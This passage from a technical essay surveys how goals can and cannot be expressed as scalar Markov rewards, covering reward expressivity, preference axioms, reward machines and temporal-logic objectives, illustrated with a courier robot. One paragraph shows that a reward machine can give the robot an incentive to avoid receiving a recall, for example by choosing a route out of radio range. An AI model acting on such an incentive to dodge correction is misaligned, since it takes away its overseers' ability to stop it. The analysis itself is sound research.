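T′((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if m′ = u(m, s′), and 0 otherwise

For the courier, m could be "North", "South" or "undecided". Under the action rule, the courier drives north from (crossroads, North) and south from (crossroads, South). As long as s includes the closures and payments, the update rule can change m from "North" to "South" if North closes, and keep it at "North" if South raises its payment by less than 5.

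Keeping the intention as a variable preserves behaviour, and it preserves revision in every situation the update rule covers. Rao and Georgeff argued in 1995 that a system in a changing environment needs such a component. Reward designers use the same technique when a goal depends on history.

Adding internal states to the world state enlarges the state space to |S| × |M| pairs, where |M| is the number of internal states. The courier's problem only triples in size, because m has three values. But a robot with ten possible intentions, each either absent or at one of five steps, has 6¹⁰ internal states, or about 60 million, for every state of the world. Its beliefs multiply that number further. If its plans can call themselves without limit, the stacks of unfinished plans can keep growing, and no finite number of internal states is enough.

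Sometimes, however, very little memory is enough. In *Constructing BDI Plans from Optimal POMDP Policies* (2008), Pereira, Gonçalves and colleagues generate AgentSpeak programs from policies for partially observable worlds. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The agent's belief that the tiger is behind a given door could be any probability between 0 and 1, but the policy needs only five internal states. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, and then opens the opposite door.

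The algorithm turns each internal state into three AgentSpeak rules, one for acting and two for choosing the next state based on what the agent hears. The resulting plans branch, so they do not have the limitation that makes Proposition 2 fail. In 100 runs the agent picked the safe door 79.5% of the time, which Pereira and colleagues say they expected. But this policy should succeed with probability 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, so either the program or the test probably did not follow it.

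Another option is to leave the goals outside the planner. *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) combines a planner for partly observable worlds with explicit goals, each with a level of desire that changes over time. The agent uses these levels when it selects a new goal to focus on, and it can still take rewarding actions unrelated to that goal.

### A reward for any policy

There is a much cheaper way to get a reward out of an agent. Take any deterministic policy π and define

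R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward as an example of a degenerate explanation, since it rewards the agent for doing whatever it does anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, following π forever earns 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and any departure from it earns less. The rewards must continue after the courier arrives. If they stopped, driving to North would earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while shuttling between the crossroads and the halfway point would earn about 5.26, so the loop would come back.

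With that precaution, every deterministic policy is optimal for some Markov reward, including one that drives the robot in circles or makes it twitch. So we can't tell whether an agent has goals from the fact that it maximises some reward. Rohin Shah makes this argument about utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts it as technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Much depends on what "goal-directed" means, and according to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses the term for roughly what looks goal-directed to us, such as behaving similarly across situations.

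The easily constructed reward preserves behaviour perfectly but usually ranks other policies wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this is hard to avoid. When randomised policies are included, any two rewards that each rate some policies above others either put all policies in the same order or rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

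Suppose π is the policy of a courier that has settled on North and would turn back if it were on the south road. One robot drives straight to South, while another goes one step south, turns round and drives to North.

| Robot | Reward of 10 at either depot | Reward for following π |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to South | 9 | 8.1 |
| Goes one step south, then drives to North | 7.29 | 9 |

The robot that takes the detour loads later, but it departs from π only once, so the cheap reward ranks it higher.

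A reward defined by the courier's own actions does not explain its behaviour, because writing that reward down requires the complete policy first. An explanation in terms of a goal is shorter and can turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone has watched the courier only on days when North was open. If its goal is to have a load on board, it should drive to South on the first day that North is closed. The action-based reward has no entry for that day, and nobody can add one without already knowing what the courier will do.

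## Which goals a scalar reward can express

A designer can make any one deterministic policy optimal by paying the agent for each action that the policy would take. But most goals allow several ways of behaving, and they also rank the ways that fall short. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which of these richer goals a Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and who can convey it only by choosing the rewards. Her task can take one of three forms:

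- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- an ordering of policies, such as "driving straight to a depot is better than taking a detour, which is better than circling the crossroads";
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

The orderings can be partial. The reward must respect every comparison that Alice has made and may settle the others either way.

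For each form of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restated the result informally as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept only the first action, only the second, or both, and for each choice there is a reward that expresses it.

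### Using the same depot twice

Suppose the courier robot makes one trip from the crossroads each morning and another each afternoon. The owner wants it to load at the same depot for both trips on a given day, but either depot will do. The state includes the robot's location and the time, but not where it loaded that morning. The robot has four deterministic policies, NN, NS, SN and SS, where the first letter is the morning's depot and the second is the afternoon's. The owner accepts only NN and SS.

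The proof that no Markov reward expresses this task relies on a basic fact about MDPs. If an optimal policy reaches some state, the action it takes there must be optimal in that state, because otherwise the agent could do better overall by changing that action. Conversely, a policy that takes an optimal action in every state it reaches is itself optimal. So:

1. If NN is optimal, going north is optimal both in the morning and in the afternoon.
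2. If SS is optimal, going south is also optimal at both times.
3. NS and SN then take an optimal action on each trip, so they are optimal too.

The owner cannot escape this by asking only that NN and SS be better than the other two, without being equally good. Let m and a be the discounted rewards for the morning and afternoon trips, with a subscript for the depot. Then

(m_N + a_N) + (m_S + a_S) = (m_N + a_S) + (m_S + a_N)

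The two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be better than both of the others.

Randomising doesn't help either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) notes that the value of a randomised policy lies between the values of the deterministic policies it mixes. If all four policies are optimal, then tossing a coin to choose the depot before each trip is also optimal, even though the courier uses different depots on half of its days.

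Abel and colleagues use an equivalent example with two states, where the agent must choose a different action in each. They show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions makes no difference. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. In each case the reward needs information about an earlier choice, and adding that choice to the state solves the problem.

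A scalar reward also cannot express a task that concerns states the agent never reaches. If Alice cares what Bob would do in such a state, no reward can capture her preference, because two policies that differ only there have the same return.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice can solve for the rewards with standard linear programming, so she doesn't have to find a proof for each new task. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. Her requirements are therefore linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards.

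For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires all of them to have the same value. It also requires them to beat, by at least some margin ε, every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then makes ε as large as it can. If the largest ε is above 0, the algorithm returns a reward that expresses the task, and otherwise no such reward exists. For the courier's two trips, the conditions include

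m_N + a_N = m_S + a_S

m_N + a_N ≥ m_N + a_S + ε

m_N + a_N ≥ m_S + a_N + ε

The two inequalities simplify to a_N − a_S ≥ ε and m_N − m_S ≥ ε. Adding them gives (m_N + a_N) − (m_S + a_S) ≥ 2ε, but the first condition makes the left-hand side 0. So ε cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports that the task is inexpressible.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of Alice's description of the task. An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so a complete ordering of them would be very long. Abel and colleagues also show that if the rewards can take only finitely many values, matching an ordering becomes NP-hard, and so probably has no efficient general solution.

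They applied the test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A scalar reward can express more sets of acceptable policies if those policies may differ in value, as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Suppose the owner wants the courier to use North at least once a day. Without discounting, a reward of 10 for each load from North and 0 for each load from South gives NN a return of 20, NS and SN 10 each, and SS, the only unacceptable policy, 0. But a robot that maximises this reward will always use North twice, so it never uses South, even though the owner allows it once a day.

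### Five axioms for a reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, without assuming any particular environment. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and ∼ means "is exactly as good as". Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

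| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B |

Independence means, for instance, that if the owner prefers a load from North to one from South, adding the same 30% chance of a breakdown to both doesn't change that preference.

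Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A mean that step t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that putting the same step in front of A and B scales the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues express this without using any utilities:

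p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t))

If γ(t) is 1, each lottery gives its two outcomes equal chances, and the axiom means the agent doesn't mind which of the two histories the step delays.

To get from the axiom to a reward, replace each side by its expected utility and multiply by 1 + γ(t). Then let A be a history h and let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0. If r(t) is the utility of step t alone, the result is

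u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, built up one step at a time. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and a factor of 0 ends an episode. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented in this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

Pitis derives a similar equation from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two plans with the same first step by how good their continuations are. Pitis applies the independence axiom only to chance events. An agent that will make a choice itself can still adapt, so the choice may be worth more to it than a lottery with the same odds.

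### A promise cannot reverse a ranking by itself

The formula has a direct consequence for promises. Put the same step t before two later histories A and B, and subtract:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

Suppose that at two o'clock the courier can either take on an extra job and deliver the parcel at six (history A) or deliver it by five (history B). If it has promised nothing, A is worth 12 and B is worth 10. Now let t be the step in which it promises delivery by five, with a discount factor γ(t) of 0.9. A is still better, by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Any reward or penalty the designer attaches to making the promise affects both histories equally, so it cancels out. A discount factor of 0 would make the courier indifferent to everything that happens after the promise. Since γ(t) is never negative, no reward or discount factor for t can make B better than A.

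A promise can therefore reverse the robot's ranking only if the later histories record it. Adding an entry for open promises to the robot's observations records the promise there, and a penalty for lateness can then depend on that entry.

Bowling and colleagues also allow rewards that depend on what the designer observes, so the owner could compute the penalty from a record that the robot never sees. The robot would then need its own memory of the promise to act on it.

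The same-depot task can't be expressed for the same reason. The owner prefers the robot to spend the afternoon at whichever depot it used that morning, North or South, so changing the morning's depot reverses the ranking of the same two afternoons. No Markov reward can produce that reversal unless the afternoon's observations show where the robot loaded earlier.

### Absolute priorities

Suppose the owner wants the courier never to accept any extra risk of hitting a cyclist for the sake of a load. The owner ranks loading safely (A) above staying put (B), and staying put above loading but hitting a cyclist on the way (C). Continuity then requires some probability of a collision at which trying to load and staying put are equally good. Under an absolute priority, no such probability exists, because trying to load is worse than staying put at any probability above zero and better at zero.

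A reward always sets an acceptable risk. If a load is worth 10 and a collision has a penalty of K, a robot that maximizes expected reward will carry the load whenever the chance of a collision is below 10/K. That threshold is 0.1% for a penalty of 10,000 and 0.001% for a penalty of a million.

A large penalty may still be good enough in a fixed environment. Suppose that any two deterministic policies with different collision risks differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, and that no policy can gain more than 10 from loads. Any K above 10,000 then ranks all deterministic policies as the owner would. But the difference in risk between randomised policies can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty ranks all randomised policies correctly.

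Absolute priorities are common in planning research. Freire and Delgado's *GUBS* discusses MDPs in which an agent may be unable to guarantee reaching its goal. One established criterion ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. Under this criterion, the courier would take an enormous detour to raise its chance of arriving from 99% to 99.001%. Few owners would want that, so the failure of continuity is sometimes a reason to reconsider the goal instead of the reward.

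### Incomparable goals

Completeness fails when someone cannot say which of two outcomes is better and doesn't regard them as equally good. Suppose the owner dislikes sending the robot through a quiet park but can't say how many extra loads would justify a crossing. Plan X brings 12 loads with three park crossings, and plan Y brings 10 loads with none. The owner ranks neither above the other. If the owner were indifferent, one more load would make X better than Y, but the owner may still be unable to compare them when X brings 13 loads. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give X and Y the same utility, which would mean the owner was indifferent.

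A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference. Let the utility of a plan be the number of loads minus w for each crossing, where w ranges from 0.5 to 2, and suppose one plan is better than another only if its utility is higher for every w in that range.

| Plan | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 12 loads, three crossings | 10.5 | 6 |
| X with a 13th load | 11.5 | 7 |
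| Y: 10 loads, no crossings | 10 | 10 |

Thirteen loads are better than 12 for every w, but neither plan with crossings is comparable with Y.

A designer could choose w = 1 and get an ordinary reward that respects the comparison the owner made. This would satisfy Abel and colleagues' definition for a partial ordering. But the reward would also rank Y above X, by 10 to 9, a ranking the owner never made.

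*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this argument about human values in general, and concludes that utility functions represent human preferences at best approximately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that people who collect preference data usually force a choice. If the owner has to choose between X and Y and picks each half the time, a learning system may infer that the two are equally good. It will then predict that the owner will choose the plan with 13 loads over Y, and treat any other answer as the owner's error.

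### Several objectives and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents that have several separate rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. They prove that if some scalar Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as the rule, then so does a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. A scalar Markov reward therefore cannot express absolute priorities among the rewards, except in trivial cases. It also cannot express a rule that ranks policies by their lowest expected return on any of the rewards.

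For example, a courier that serves two districts could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | Parcels to the east | Parcels to the west | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the east all day | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the west all day | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Drive back and forth | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An owner who cares about the worse-served district prefers the last policy, driving back and forth. But no weighted sum selects it, because when the weights add up to 1, it scores 4 and the better of the first two policies scores at least 5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the failure to select such compromises as a known limit of weighted sums.

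The robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide which district to serve. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, distinguish two aims by which to judge this policy. The first is to serve both districts well each day. The coin toss is bad by this standard, because one district gets nothing each day. The designer can express this aim by rewarding the robot each evening with the smaller of the day's two totals, as long as the state includes the totals so far. The second aim is to serve both districts well on average. The coin toss is then the best policy, because each district averages 5 parcels a day. No scalar reward can express the second aim, because it would have to rate the coin toss above both of its outcomes, which violates independence.

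Defenders of scalar reward reply that a robot with the second aim would abandon its plan if it applied the same rule again after the toss. Once the coin has come up east, serving the east all day gives the districts 10 and 0, while driving back and forth gives them 4 each. The robot would then switch to driving back and forth, much like the courier that gives in to temptation at the lay-by. Bowling and colleagues suggest excluding this with a principle of sequential consistency, which requires that what is best after some history not depend on alternatives that didn't happen. The principle follows from independence, but they find it much harder to reject than independence itself. An owner who values giving both districts a fair chance could still reject the principle, or could treat the toss as part of the history and reward its fairness.

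Skalse and Abate also cover risk aversion. Suppose the owner values a day's earnings by their square root, and the robot can choose between a job that pays 5 for certain and one that pays 11 or nothing with equal probability. If it has earned nothing so far, the safe job gives a value of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble an expected value of ½√11 ≈ 1.66. If it has already earned 100, the safe job gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.27, so the gamble is better. The right choice depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward can't reflect unless the state includes them.

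Their theorem is more general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all possible trajectories in the same order, then the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. A designer therefore can't turn an ordinary return into its square root or logarithm by choosing a different Markov reward. Some environments are exceptions, such as a tree-shaped one, where only one route leads to each state, so the current state is enough to work out the past. But a reward built for such an environment would not generally produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

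### Rewards that suit only one environment

Some tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting point but doesn't have to do so.

Suppose the owner tells the courier never to go anywhere it cannot return from. If Mill Lane is a one-way street with no route back, the designer can penalise entering it. If the council then opens a return route from Mill Lane and closes the one from Dock Road, the penalty is on the wrong street. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task, meaning one stated in terms of what is possible, and any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. But no single reward does so in all environments, unless the task does not actually depend on what is possible. The designer must therefore work out which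 places allow a return before writing the reward, and reinforcement learning is often meant for environments where nobody has done this.

Abel and colleagues found a similar problem even when the set of acceptable policies stays the same. Their example has two environments, each with the same two states. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, this policy keeps the agent in the first state, so she has to reward being there. In the second environment, it keeps the agent in the second state, so she has to reward being there instead.

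This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice could reward actions, she could assign a reward of 1 to action 1 in the first state and 1 to action 2 in the second, which would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards on actions, but they don't give one. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers rewards on actions, so it better supports the view that translating a goal into a reward can fail to preserve revision.

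### Whether a single number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote the paper's reasons for preferring a scalar. Silver and his co-authors argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward covers the special cases, whereas a method designed for one special case usually doesn't generalise. At a 2015 talk on multiple objectives, Sutton had gone further, remarking that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

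The claim about weighted combinations is correct but covers only some of the ways to combine objectives. The claim about risk is correct if the state includes enough of the past. Vamplew and colleagues reply to the claim about generality that a scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general.

Their most practical argument is that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt faster when its owner's priorities change. Suppose the courier has learned that plan X brings 12 loads and three park crossings. If the owner raises the penalty for a crossing from 1 to 2, it can immediately lower its value for X from 9 to 6. If it has stored only the 9, it can't tell how much the crossings subtracted, and must learn again from the new rewards. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the objectives separate usually takes more computation, and that scalar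 reward is enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They note that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which operate on different timescales, and conclude that no single signal could combine them. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also criticize scalar reward but reject this inference. They point out that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever makes one drive more urgent than another.

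Hamidi and Deacon use Bowling and colleagues' axioms to make two other objections. The first is that completeness fails because evolution keeps producing organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing ranks one above the other. This is a good reason not to describe evolution as maximising a reward, but it is a weaker objection to the reward hypothesis, because neither the grass nor the grasshopper has to choose between the two ways of life. The second is that many biological drives keep an organism within limits, such as a survivable temperature range, and goals with such constraints can violate independence.

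Bowling and colleagues take neither side, because their theorem doesn't show that anyone's goals ought to satisfy the axioms. Someone who thinks every rational goal satisfies them can accept the reward hypothesis and treat absolute priorities and incomparable values as confusions or approximations, but anyone who thinks these can be reasonable has to reject it. Evidence that people choose inconsistently doesn't settle the matter either, since people can have consistent goals and pursue them badly.

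### The same goal in different forms

Even when a single number can express a goal, a designer may have reasons to store the goal in another form. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, examine the simplest translation, which gives an outcome a high utility if the goal holds when the plan ends and a low one otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then

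EU(plan) = U_low + (U_high − U_low) × P(goal | plan)

so the plan with the highest expected utility is also the one most likely to succeed. They show that this equivalence holds only for utilities with two values of this kind.

Many everyday goals need more than two values. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of delivering a parcel by five and otherwise loses it. Another has an 80% chance of delivering it by five and otherwise delivers it ten minutes late. The first is more likely to achieve the goal, but if a punctual delivery is worth 10, a slightly late one 8 and a lost parcel 0, the first plan is worth 9 on average and the second 9.6.

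Haddawy and Hanks therefore add deadlines, partial success and the cost of resources to the utility, but keep the goal as an explicit formula. A planner can work backwards from a formula, looking for actions whose effects match it and ignoring the rest. If the planner can only compare finished plans, it has to complete both plans and work out all their possible outcomes, and the comparison doesn't show how to improve the worse one. In 1991 Doyle and a co-author had also defined goals in terms of preferences, and found that only some of the usual ways of reasoning with goals remained valid.

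Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to start planning from, because a cook can begin with one dish, while the first only rules out places to eat. Formats for goals also differ in which computations they allow. In Abel and Ho's comparison, absolute priorities are more expressive than Markov rewards but don't support dynamic programming, which efficiently computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many more formats.

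Form also matters when an agent combines goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, which lies to one side of the direct path to the big one. In another situation, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece on the other side. If the rat wants all three, averaging its best routes from the two situations would take it straight to the big piece, and it would miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks with many parts, because an agent can't easily split the value of a whole task into reusable pieces. It proposes that agents keep predictions of when they will achieve each goal or violate each constraint, and reuse those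 predictions across tasks.

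## Goals that depend on history: reward machines and temporal logic

A Markov reward can't make the courier robot use the same depot twice or keep a promise, because the reward can't depend on what the robot did earlier. Adding memory to the state solves this, but the designer has to decide what to store. Storing the whole history would always be enough, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and could hardly learn from experience. A reward machine stores much less. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a finite set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards.

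### A reward machine for a delivery

Suppose the owner wants the courier robot to collect a parcel, deliver it and return to base. If the owner recalls the robot on the way, it should return at once. The reward machine for this goal starts in the state "collect" and reacts to four events that the robot can detect.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect | recalled | return | 0 |
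| collect | parcel on board, not recalled | deliver | 0 |
| deliver | recalled | return | 0 |
| deliver | parcel delivered, not recalled | return | 10 |
| return | at base | finished | 5 |

If none of the listed events occurs, the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward. It enters "return" after either a delivery or a recall, because the robot's remaining task is the same in both cases.

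In the formal definition, a function δᵤ gives the next machine state, and a labelling function L(s, a, s′) gives the events that occur when action a takes the world from s to s′. Pairing each world state s with each machine state u produces an ordinary MDP, called the product. Its transition probabilities are the same as for the earlier policy over internal states, except that the machine state replaces the intention and the update rule is u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the latest transition between pairs. At the crossroads, the best policy is now to head for a depot if the machine state is "collect", for the customer if it is "deliver" and for base if it is "return".

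The machine makes the robot obey a recall but can still leave it with a reason to avoid receiving one. Suppose the customer and the base are each two steps from the crossroads, in opposite directions, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot is at the crossroads with the parcel, delivering it and then returning is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.9⁵ × 5, or about 11.95. After a recall, returning is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. So if the robot can reach the customer through a tunnel without radio reception, it may have a reason to go that way, because a recall couldn't reach it there.

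A reward machine with a single state is just a Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish histories by any pattern recognisable with a fixed amount of memory, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can't count without limit. For example, if the courier's daily total for each of two districts can be anything from 0 to 10, a machine that rewards it for the smaller total needs 11 × 11 = 121 states.

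In reinforcement learning, the agent usually can't see the reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide it, since someone had to program it. After each step, an agent that knows its reward machine can work out what reward that step would have earned in every other machine state. If the courier passes the customer's house while it is still collecting, it can also learn something about delivering.

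### A machine that remembers a choice

The owner who wants each day's two loads to come from the same depot can use a reward machine that starts each morning in the state "undecided".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | loaded at North | North | 0 |
| undecided | loaded at South | South | 0 |
| North | loaded at North | finished | 10 |
| North | loaded at South | finished | 0 |
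| South | loaded at South | finished | 10 |
| South | loaded at North | finished | 0 |

Without discounting, using the same depot twice earns 10 and using both earns 0. The proof that no Markov reward can express this goal relied on the robot being in the same state every afternoon, wherever it loaded that morning. In the product, the afternoon state depends on where the robot loaded, so going north can be best after loading at North but not after loading at South.

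The machine state "North" functions as an intention. It records how the robot settled a tie, and it makes South a bad choice for the rest of the day. A small rise in South's payment doesn't change the state, because the machine has no event for such a rise.

Like an intention, it needs a rule for when to give up. If North closes at noon, the machine in the table leaves the robot with no reward to earn. The designer can fix this by adding a transition from "North" to "South" when North closes, which gives the robot a form of single-minded persistence. Without this transition, the translation preserves the robot's behaviour on ordinary days but not its ability to revise its intention.

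The machine enters the state "North" only when the robot loads there, whereas a courier with an intention chooses North earlier, at the crossroads. To record that choice, the designer could add a "choose North" action and have the labelling function report it as an event. The machine would then contain an explicit intention under another name.

### Goals as formulas

Designing such machines by hand is laborious when goals are complicated. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems, lets the designer instead write a formula that is true or false of an entire infinite run. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has the operators □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", U for "until" and one for "at the next step". The formula ψ U φ requires φ to become true at some point, unlike the "until" in Rao and Georgeff's persistence rules, which allows ψ to hold forever.

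| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Achievement: get a load | ◇ loaded |
| Maintenance: keep the battery charged | □ charged |
| Deadline: deliver by five o'clock | ¬five U delivered |
| Repetition: keep coming back to base | □◇ base |
| Loyalty: never use both depots | □¬north ∨ □¬south |

The deadline formula means that the robot delivers the parcel by five o'clock. The repetition formula means that however many times the robot has visited base, it will visit again. In the last formula, "north" and "south" stand for loading at the north and south depots.

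A policy's value is the probability that it makes the formula true, so delivering a parcel one minute late is as bad as never delivering it. Because the formula describes a single run, it can't require that the courier always be *able* to return to base. Skalse and Abate call this kind of goal modal. A logic with branching futures, like Rao and Georgeff's, can express it.

### From a formula to a reward

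*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to train an agent to satisfy a formula. A program translates the formula into an automaton, which is like a reward machine without the rewards. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The designer forms the product of the automaton and the MDP, attaches rewards to the accepting states and applies an ordinary learning algorithm.

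The automaton for "◇ loaded" needs only two states, "not yet" and "done", and only "done" is accepting. The automaton for the loyalty formula has to track whether the robot has used neither depot, only North, only South or both, and every state except "both" is accepting. Translating the formula into an automaton therefore creates the memory of the robot's choice automatically.

Choosing the rewards is harder. The simplest method gives a fixed reward for every visit to an accepting state, but with discounting this can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Another method ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ after each visit to an accepting state, and rewards the agent only if the run ends that way. A run that would otherwise visit accepting states infinitely often is then certain to earn the reward.

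Suppose the courier should keep coming back to base forever, and must choose one of two routes for good. There is a 60% chance that the bridge will always be open and a 40% chance that it will never open. The ferry always runs, but it sinks with probability q on each trip, so the robot is sure to be lost eventually. The bridge is better, because it makes the formula true with probability 0.6 and the ferry with probability 0. From its first visit to base, a robot that uses the ferry earns the reward with probability

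(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λq)

If λ is 0.99 and the ferry sinks once in a thousand trips, this probability is about 0.91, so the robot wrongly chooses the ferry. Raising λ to 0.9999 lowers the probability to 0.09, and the robot chooses the bridge. But if the ferry sank once in a million trips, the probability would be 0.99 even with the higher λ. Alur and colleagues explain that for each environment, some λ is large enough, but the designer needs to know the transition probabilities to find it.

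### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable with discounted rewards, even for a goal as simple as "◇ loaded". To adapt their example, suppose the courier can get a load from an automatic hatch or a queue. The hatch either provides a load at once or jams forever. The queue serves the courier with a fixed probability at each step, so if that probability is above 0, the courier is certain to get a load eventually. The queue is therefore the right choice whenever the hatch might jam, however slowly the queue moves.

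1. Suppose first that the hatch always works and the queue never moves. Any suitable reward must give the hatch a higher return, by some margin.
2. Now let the queue move, but so slowly that the robot will almost certainly wait for a very long time. Discounting makes everything after the wait nearly worthless, so the return from queueing hardly changes.
3. Let the hatch jam very occasionally. Its return falls only slightly and is still higher than the queue's.
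4. The queue is now certain to provide a load and the hatch isn't, but the reward still favours the hatch.

Raising the discount factor helps only if the queue is fast enough. Suppose a load is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.999 and the hatch works 99% of the time, so using the hatch is worth 9.9. If joining the queue takes one step and the robot then has a 50% chance of being served at each step, queueing is worth about 9.98. If that chance is only 1%, queueing is worth about 9.09. Giving the reward function more memory doesn't help either, because the proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

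A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has to get a load within ten steps, the machine can count the steps and give a reward of 10 on the tenth if the robot has succeeded. Every successful run then has a return of 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.87, however early the robot got its load. The expected return is proportional to the probability of success, so it ranks all policies correctly in every environment.

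The designer can also have the robot maximise its average reward per step over an infinite run, without discounting. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot gets a load, a policy's average equals the probability that the robot ever gets one. A similar machine works for "always". But Alur and colleagues show that no single machine expresses "□◇ base" in every environment. Visits to base can be so rare that a robot certain to keep returning has a lower average than one that usually returns often but has a small chance of never returning.

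They left open whether a designer who knows the states and actions, but not the probabilities, could build a suitable machine for each case. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL formula, but not always possible without the machine's memory. Any policy optimal for the resulting reward is also optimal for the formula, though the reward may rank the other policies incorrectly.

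### What a learner can guarantee

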